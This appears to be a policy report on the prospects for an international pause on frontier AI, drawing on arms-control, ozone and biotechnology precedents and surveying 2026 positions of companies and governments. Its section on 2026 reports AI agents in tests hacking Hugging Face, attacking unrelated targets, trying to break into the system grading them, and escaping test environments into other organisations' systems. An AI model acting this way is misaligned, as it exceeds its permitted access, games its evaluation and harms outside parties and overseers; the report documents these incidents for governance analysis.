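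But American security guarantees were neither necessary nor sufficient to stop countries from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France built them despite belonging to NATO, while Switzerland, Brazil and Argentina gave up their nuclear ambitions without such guarantees. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped most where a country would hold back if its neighbours did, because each could rely on inspections of the others. An alliance could then protect them against states that already had the bomb.

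The United States and China could offer smaller countries similar incentives to join a pause, by promising to protect those that gave up frontier AI or to share its benefits with them. Nobody could make the same offer to the United States or China. The NPT restrained countries without nuclear weapons, but it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs, with only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament.

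### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every UN member has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

Several features made the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, easy to keep. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, often to the same customers, though these still needed research. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back that research around 1980, when it saw little chance of regulation, and resumed it once limits looked likely. It accepted international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and a fund, which has spent more than $4 billion, paid to convert their factories. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty,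 so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, scientists later traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions were back near their earlier level.

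The wind carried the emissions across China's border, so nobody needed permission to enter the country to detect them. The violators were companies trying to save money, so the government lost little by stopping them. The extra emissions were exposed about six years after they began, but the delay did limited harm because ozone damage builds up slowly. AI would allow much less time to detect violations, at most a year in the main example of Gan's model.

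### How an AI pause compares

| Agreement | What members gave up | Could outsiders see cheating? | What a cheat could gain | Who stayed outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | The atomic bomb | Only with intrusive inspections | Possibly a monopoly on the bomb | Soviet Union | Never adopted |
| Partial test ban (1963) | Tests in air, water and space | Yes, from debris | Little, since underground tests stayed legal | France, China | Testing moved underground |
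| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germ weapons | Hardly | A weapon of uncertain use | Few states | Large Soviet violation |
| NPT (in force 1970) | The option of building a bomb | Often | A deterrent | India, Israel, Pakistan | Nine nuclear states |
| Full test ban (1996) | All test explosions | Yes, except very small ones | Little for old nuclear powers, more for new ones | Nine required states have not ratified | Mostly observed, never in force |
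| Montreal Protocol (1987) | CFCs | Yes, from air samples | Modest profits | Eventually nobody | Production down about 99% |
| AI pause | More capable AI | Large data centres, but not small sites or most research | Perhaps lasting dominance | Not yet known | None yet |

The biggest weakness of an AI pause is how much a country could gain by cheating. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, while AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances add little. A secret bomb would have given Iran a deterrent, but a secret superintelligence, if it stayed under control, might give its owner power over everyone else.

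AI companies also have no substitute product that would make up for their losses under a pause. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Just as the prospect of regulation revived DuPont's research, a pause might lead companies to put more effort into specialised products based on current models. But those products would not remove the military reasons for wanting superintelligence.

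AI development is harder to detect than atmospheric nuclear tests but easier to detect than germ weapons, because large data centres are conspicuous and small clusters are not. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced a similar problem and left out the tests they could not check. A similar exemption for small clusters would be riskier, because work done on them can make the next large training run much more productive.

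Having only a few leading states in AI helps a little, but the Baruch Plan also depended mainly on two governments, and it failed. A better reason for hope is that China and the United States are more evenly matched in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think parity between the superpowers would have made a balanced bargain easier to find.

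The argument about who goes first would probably return. Under MIRI's draft, the US and China would both stop large training runs and register their chips within the same 120 days, which is fairer than Baruch's timetable. But China would give up more by registering, because it would reveal how many chips it has smuggled and how many it can make. These are much like the two cards Wallace described. If the agreement then collapsed, Washington would know where to tighten its export controls. The register would also show each government where the other's data centres are, and the draft permits attacks on data centres as a last resort.

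Negotiators could reduce this problem as Oppenheimer's group proposed, by arranging the facilities so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. For AI, that could mean putting similar amounts of computing power in neutral countries, or having both sides reveal chips in matching batches instead of all at once, though neither would remove the risk entirely.

Private ownership could make AI harder or easier to restrain than nuclear weapons. Companies can lobby against a treaty, which the Manhattan Project could not do. But if a company broke the rules on its own, its government could blame the company and shut it down, much as China did with the foam makers.

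### Could shared fear outweigh these disadvantages?

Katzke and Futerman make the best argument that an AI pause could succeed where the Baruch Plan failed, which is that losing control of a superintelligence would also threaten its developer. A country that secretly built atomic bombs in 1950 saw itself as safer, but a country that feared losing control of a superintelligence would have reason not to build one even if nobody was monitoring it.

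A simple calculation shows how much fear this takes. Suppose that a leader values winning with a superintelligence at 1, continuing the pause at 0 and losing control at −k. If q is the chance of losing control, building it is worth (1 − q) − q × k, so the leader should hold back when

q > 1 / (1 + k).

If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good, a 9% risk is enough. If it is only twice as bad, the risk must be above 33%.

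Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Fear has helped bring about treaties before. The partial test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

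In 1946, however, widespread fear was not enough to produce an agreement. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb did, and many people expected the next war to destroy whole cities. But the American and Soviet governments each mainly feared the other's bomb, which was a reason to have their own. Stalin does not seem to have been very afraid of the weapon itself. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe the risk of AI accidents as subtler and more dependent on theory than the danger from nuclear weapons.

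Leaders of AI companies can have this kind of fear and still build the technology. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, according to Scher and colleagues. That is above the 9% in the example, yet his company, Anthropic, builds frontier models. The calculation compares building with a pause that everyone keeps, but a company or government that expects its rivals to go ahead does not have that choice. Fear would therefore do more to sustain an agreement than to start one, unless both governments became convinced of the danger at about the same time.

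## When have scientists and states held back without a binding treaty?

Scientists and governments have sometimes stopped work on a technology without a binding agreement, as the nuclear powers did when they paused testing in 1958. Biology has the best-documented cases. The first concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms.

### Recombinant DNA

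In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in a lab dish. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg called off the experiment in early 1972. But by the summer of 1973 other researchers had found much easier ways to join DNA.

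In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics they didn't already resist. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated any harm. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

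The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months, until 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, some scientists there feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the moratorium permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the research unless scientists took the danger seriously. They reached agreement by grading experiments by risk and matching each grade with precautions. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most work resume, but that researchers keep putting off the most dangerous experiments, such as copying toxin genes.

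In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. The riskiest permitted work needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH relaxed the rules about two and a half years later, in December 1978, and anyone who wanted special precautions then had to justify them, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

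Congress never passed a law on the subject. The National Library of Medicine attributes researchers' compliance to professional duty and to money, since the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its support. In Britain, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments named in the letter. One company that sold enzymes for cutting DNA enclosed a notice forbidding customers to use them for those experiments.

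Scientists also expected the halt to be short, and they wanted to set the rules themselves before politicians did. Compliance became harder once scientists were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a University of California team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team said it had destroyed the results and started again.

Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that researchers have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments since the moratorium, without any documented harm to public health. Scientists therefore never faced the hardest test of the moratorium, which would have been evidence that the danger was real and that they should give up the work for decades. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, because they involved much stronger economic self-interest and ethical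 conflict.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar. Scientists kept their voluntary moratorium, which delayed their work by only a few months, but the Soviet Union broke the binding treaty.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, and governments began to worry about cloned babies. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against human reproductive cloning in 2001. Nearly every government supported that aim, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and Belgium refused to accept. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The treaty failed because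 governments could not agree on whether to extend the ban beyond reproductive cloning. Talks on superintelligence could fail in the same way if some governments insisted on limiting ordinary AI too.

Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning under their own laws, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. But the bans have had little demand to restrain, because few people want a human clone and most attempts to clone animals fail or produce unhealthy offspring.

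Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that future generations would inherit. After the editing tool CRISPR made this much easier, scientists followed the same steps as in the 1970s, which *Trust in Science* describes as informal talks, then a published call for a ban on some uses, then a large conference. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none clearly allowed it.

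In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, despite a scientific norm against implanting edited embryos. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime. The norm alone did not prevent the first attempt, but the punishment may have deterred others, since nobody is known to have repeated the experiment.

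Companies are now testing the limits on embryo editing, a case that fits Berg's warning about economic self-interest well. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would research embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not try to start a pregnancy unless it could show that the method was safe. According to press reports, it had looked at countries where the work might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates.

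### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Scientists could in principle build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and antibiotics might not work against it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. Several of them had previously pursued that goal, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They opposed creating the bacteria even with engineered safeguards and wanted funders to refuse support, Common Dreams reports. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was among those who had stopped their own research, according to ZME Science. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025.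 Some of the organisers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create mirror life in the long term.

Institutions have moved more slowly. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Britain's main research funder only added the topic to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in the article, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

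A moratorium on mirror life would also have to define which research it covers. Scientists want to keep studying mirror-image proteins, which could be useful as medicines, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that complete sets of mirror proteins or genes could be key steps towards a living organism.

Scientists gave up little when they stopped trying to create mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment sees few substantial benefits in the bacteria, and *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes the research as a small field with little funding, decades from success unless something such as AI sped it up. Their decision is still encouraging because they abandoned their own goal in response to a theoretical argument, before any accident. AI researchers who accept a theoretical argument about superintelligence would have to give up far more.

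### Attempts to count the cases

Three works collect examples of restraint to challenge the idea that people always build a valuable technology once they can. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists ten groups of technologies that seem to have substantial economic value but have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, human cloning and some medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Countries with very different cultures have also adopted similar limits without negotiating them. The list relies on Grace's own guesses about value and includes weapons that Grace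 concedes may not be useful.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases the group has investigated and lists 11 plausible ones it has not.

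| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, political decisions and accidents elsewhere |
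| Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms are strongest when regulators enforce them. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development, because builders get less practice. For example, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protests slowed construction from about 1970.

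AI Impacts' main reservation is that a vaccine maker could not have collected the trillions of dollars that an earlier end to the pandemic might have saved. The temptation for any one company may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has compiled the longest list of possible cases of technological restraint, with about 160 entries. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The examples include Japan's 250-year ban on firearms, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than a theory of rational self-interest would predict. The forum version, *The History,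 Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, says this should make people only slightly more optimistic and that many of the cases need further analysis.

The three lists overlap heavily. Nuclear and biological technologies appear in all of them, so the lists are not independent evidence.

### Which cases resemble AI?

Many abandoned technologies would have been little use to anyone. Maas cites the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the 2/3 power of its yield, so a 10-gigaton bomb would destroy only about 460 times the area of a one-megaton bomb, despite being 10,000 times as powerful. Ten thousand one-megaton bombs would do far more damage, so a government needed no moral restraint to reject the plan. Electric cars, another of Maas's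 examples, lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century at least partly because their batteries were poor.

The next table sorts the main cases roughly by how much someone could have gained by going ahead.

| Technology | Gain for whoever went ahead | Who could have done it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gigaton bomb | Very little | One or two states | Never built |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Nobody yet, though a few laboratories were working towards it | Known projects stopped |
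| Reproductive cloning | Small | Many laboratories | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Small now, perhaps large later | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | One known violator |
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | Many laboratories | Seven-month halt, then rules |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Dozens of states | Some countries stopped and others built |
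| Geoengineering | At least tens of billions of dollars a year for a large country | Several large states | Never used at scale |
| Frontier AI | Very large, and partly available already | A few companies, mainly in two countries | No general halt |

Geoengineering and nuclear power show that people can forgo large gains for decades. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of geoengineering at only $1–10 billion a year, so a large country could profit from doing it alone. But neither case involves much rivalry. Italy gave up nuclear power and pays more for electricity, but French reactors do not threaten it. A country that holds off on geoengineering can still start later, and it benefits if someone else acts first. By contrast, a government that gives up frontier AI may fear that a rival will use AI against it.

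States have also given up nuclear weapons programmes despite intense rivalry, but many had an ally's protection or could rely on inspections of their neighbours. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust, are a better example of restraint without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned them even though an attempt to ban them had failed. All three had nuclear bombs, which were more useful.

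The small number of frontier AI developers makes a norm of restraint less likely to be broken. If each of n capable groups has a 1% chance of breaking the norm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for five groups and 63% for a hundred. The risk will grow if better methods let more groups reach the frontier.

However, one violation may matter much more in AI than in gene editing or nuclear power. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the authorities could still stop further experiments. One unsafe nuclear plant doesn't make the world's other reactors more dangerous. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, in which case a norm as effective as those around nuclear power would still be inadequate.

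Scientists have most influence over a technology while it is new, and AI Impacts doubts that a research taboo could work in AI, where so many people have already invested their careers. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way. Nobody has built superintelligence or mirror bacteria, but companies can sell each improved AI model on the way to superintelligence, while partial progress toward a mirror bacterium earns almost nothing.

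### A stop or a delay?

Lists of past restraint omit many cases because technologies that people abandoned early leave few records. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it is, and that people later assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. Researchers who look for restraint may also overcount it by crediting caution when the real obstacle was cost or poor engineering.

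To estimate how often restraint works, somebody would have to count the dangerous and valuable technologies that people went on to build, as well as the successes. None of the three attempts has counted the technologies that were built, so the 160 candidate cases cannot be used to estimate the odds for an AI pause.

A delay can also look like a permanent stop for a long time. When *Trust in Science* appeared in 2017, the norm against heritable gene editing seemed intact, but He Jiankui broke it the next year. Geoengineering research was taboo for about three decades, until the editor of a major climate journal challenged this in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. In 2025, a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million to develop sunlight-reflecting particles.

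A short calculation shows how little an unbroken record proves. Suppose that a norm has the same chance of failing each year. If it has held for n years, that yearly chance could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and the norm would still have had a 5% chance of lasting this long. For mirror bacteria, after two years, the limit is 78%. For human cloning, after 29 years, it is about 10%. A norm with a 10% yearly chance of failing would have only a 12% chance of surviving for 20 years. The true risk for cloning may be much lower, but nearly three decades without a known clone are not enough to show that.

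The recombinant DNA moratorium held for seven months, which gave scientists enough time to agree on precautions, its only purpose. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that the local rules that followed around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. This record is better evidence for a short AI halt with a clear task and an end date than for MIRI's proposed halt, which could last decades.

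## Which governments and companies would accept a pause now?

None of the governments or companies that would have to carry out a pause supports one now. The clearest calls to stop come from research groups and campaigners, who do not control chips or laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down. The American and Chinese governments have not committed to either a pause or a slowdown.

| Who | Position in December 2026 | Main condition or reservation |
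|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Pause | Would resume slowly if China refused a deal |
| Future of Life Institute | Halt on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself | Would allow superintelligence once scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Anthropic | Pacing | Wants to keep the US lead over China |
| OpenAI | Pacing | Would tie each new level of capability to safeguards |
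| Elon Musk (xAI) | Pacing | Has endorsed Amodei's call to slow down |
| Meta | Neither | Opposes a coordinated slowdown |
| US government | Neither | Wants companies to police themselves |
| Chinese government | Neither | Wants open development and a bigger say in global rules |
| 20 countries led by Finland and Norway | Neither | Want testing, and perhaps an international institution |

The Future of Life Institute's current demands don't depend on a treaty. *Statement*, by the institute's head (Aguirre, 2026), asks every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. Countries would also bar companies that ignored basic safety requirements from their markets. A country with no frontier developers could still impose such a ban, which would make stronger models less profitable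 but would not stop training in the United States or China.

### What changed during 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Amodei writes that the agents behaved like a fanatical group, attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. The attack hurt nobody and cost little. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

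Other companies had milder incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta reported a test in which a model reached beyond its environment. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning about the threat to humanity. Within days Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

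The incidents therefore moved executives towards pacing and governments towards a series of declarations, but moved neither towards a pause. The Hugging Face attack was a much smaller shock than the Cuban missile crisis, which preceded the partial test ban.

### Companies that want to slow down

Anthropic came closest to endorsing a pause in a report of 4 June, which said that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The headline of The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) goes further than the report, since Anthropic asked for an option and attached conditions to it. Major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Anthropic was in effect describing an assurance problem when it warned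 that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead, and that training is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

By September Amodei was arguing for pacing, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination raises legal problems and would need government support.
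3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic has committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. They would also be useful in a pause, because someone with an office, a badge and a company laptop would have a good chance of noticing a forbidden training run. But a company that invited evaluators in can send them away, so a pause would need a law giving them the right to stay.

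For the third step, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. A pause would restrict both countries more than the hardest of these agreements, since neither could keep improving its models.

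In an essay on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

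Only the first reason depends on what China does, and a verified pause by both countries would answer it. The second applies to any pause, though people would keep the benefits of existing models. The third is a judgement about how fast safety research can advance. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe the opposite, but the company would make that judgement itself.

"Undesirable" is hard to reconcile with the June report, in which Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". The two statements are consistent if Anthropic wants the world to be able to pause but not to do so yet. Amodei has also said that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined.

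The AI Futures Project published its reply a day after the November essay. Its main differences with Amodei are these:

| Question | Amodei | Lifland, for the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI research pause now? | No | Yes, as soon as possible |
| How much extra time would make AI safe? | A year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Many years |
| Is a deal with China necessary? | Worth pursuing, but mentioned only sparingly in November | Probably |
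| What should the law limit? | Models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, and their early use in AI research | The computing power that companies spend on AI research, with longer waiting periods |

The disagreement about time matters most. Even the year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the US lead, so under his plan the US would need either to widen that lead, which is one purpose of the plan's export controls, or to persuade China to slow down too.

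Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposed laws and welcomes Anthropic's own 14-day wait before it uses a new model in AI research. Lifland's team predicts that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps would slow AI far less than a pause would.

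OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic to talk about stopping. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international ways of "determining when and how development should slow or stop". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) also reports that Altman thinks pacing does not mean stopping and that progress will remain rapid. Altman agreed to accept embedded evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition rules to act on safety.

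In November OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they pass each limit only once they have adequate safeguards. Such a limit could turn into a pause, because companies would have to stop whenever their safeguards fell behind. They would first have to agree on a measure of capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that most want to slow down, disagree on one. OpenAI suggested pretraining loss. Kaplan, at Anthropic, objects that companies could easily game that measure and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

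Musk posted his support, "Dario is right", within hours of the September essay. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. A large company outside an agreement could use the slowdown to catch up with those inside it, which helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI ask for legislation as well as voluntary promises.

Investors are another obstacle to a pause. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI put off its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices are betting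 on rapid growth, and they probably expect much of it to come from stronger models.

### Washington

In a speech at the UN on 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That rules out, for now, any plan for an international body to run a pause, but not a deal between two governments. After visiting Beijing earlier in the year, Trump said the US and China had discussed cooperating on AI safety.

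A week after the UN speech, on 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI in general. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

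- Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not hack other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not limit training or create any new legal requirement. The outside auditors would judge whether a company's controls work, not whether it should be training the model.

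Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and its text does not rule out later laws. But David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord will make a pause less likely, because the government can cite it as a reason not to legislate.

The administration has nevertheless restricted AI models when it saw a threat to national security. An executive order in June gave the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release. Later that month, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to two of them. These measures delay the use of finished models, while companies can keep training the next ones. But the measures show that the White House is more willing to intervene than to bind itself to other countries.

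In January 2027 the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress. They could pass stricter safety rules, but Trump could veto them until his term ends in January 2029. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, as the House did when it added three chip bills to the annual defence bill. This would work better for audits and reporting duties than for a pause, because a president would be more willing to risk losing the whole bill to prevent a halt to a major industry.

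Polls suggest that many Americans would accept more restraint than their government has proposed. In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 US adults about an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% supported it and 13% opposed it. The question mentioned the signatories but nobody who disagreed, which probably raised support. It also described a worldwide pause, so the result does not show how many Americans would want the United States to stop alone.

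In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The figure combines two quite different answers, and the institute campaigns for such a ban. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026.

### Beijing

Chinese officials have not endorsed a slowdown. On 14 September, when asked about Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI. He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

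*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who believe the leading American companies want safety rules to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. It points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that Anthropic had signed contracts for computing power worth $35 billion with one supplier, $45 billion with another and more than $100 billion with a third. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that large companies can afford audits and testing that later entrants would struggle to pay for.

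The contracts show that Anthropic expects to keep growing, but its fears could still be sincere, since it needs chips to serve customers and do safety research as well as to train stronger models. A foreign government cannot easily tell these uses apart, however, and Anthropic's support for chip controls gives China another reason to doubt its motives. There is similar suspicion in Washington, where Sacks called Amodei's proposal "a regulatory capture".

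Liu's argument is stronger against pacing than against a pause, because audits cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, whereas a limit on training would stop the leaders first. A pause would still lock in countries' ranking when it began, with China second. Chinese companies would also be unable to improve the open models that win them foreign users. According to Global Times, a spring 2026 report put these models' share of Hugging Face downloads at 41%, above the American share.

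China's proposals, the Global AI Governance Initiative and a cooperation organisation it put forward in 2025, would give developing countries more access to AI and more say over its rules, but neither would limit training. They do commit China in principle to international governance, which Trump has rejected. Xi said during a visit to Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

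That visit produced the only new AI agreement between the two governments. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they decided to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one country, officials there could use the channel to warn the other country. The announcement does not require either government to disclose training runs or admit inspectors.

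Secure lines between senior officials come in the second stage of MIRI's path to a treaty, before any limits on training. The incident channel is a modest version of that step. It depends on a fragile relationship, since the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months at the same summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, nevertheless saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability outlast the two presidents' personal diplomacy.

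### Other governments and the UN

On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in a farewell address. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. America and China can each veto the council's resolutions, so it could impose a pause only if both agreed.

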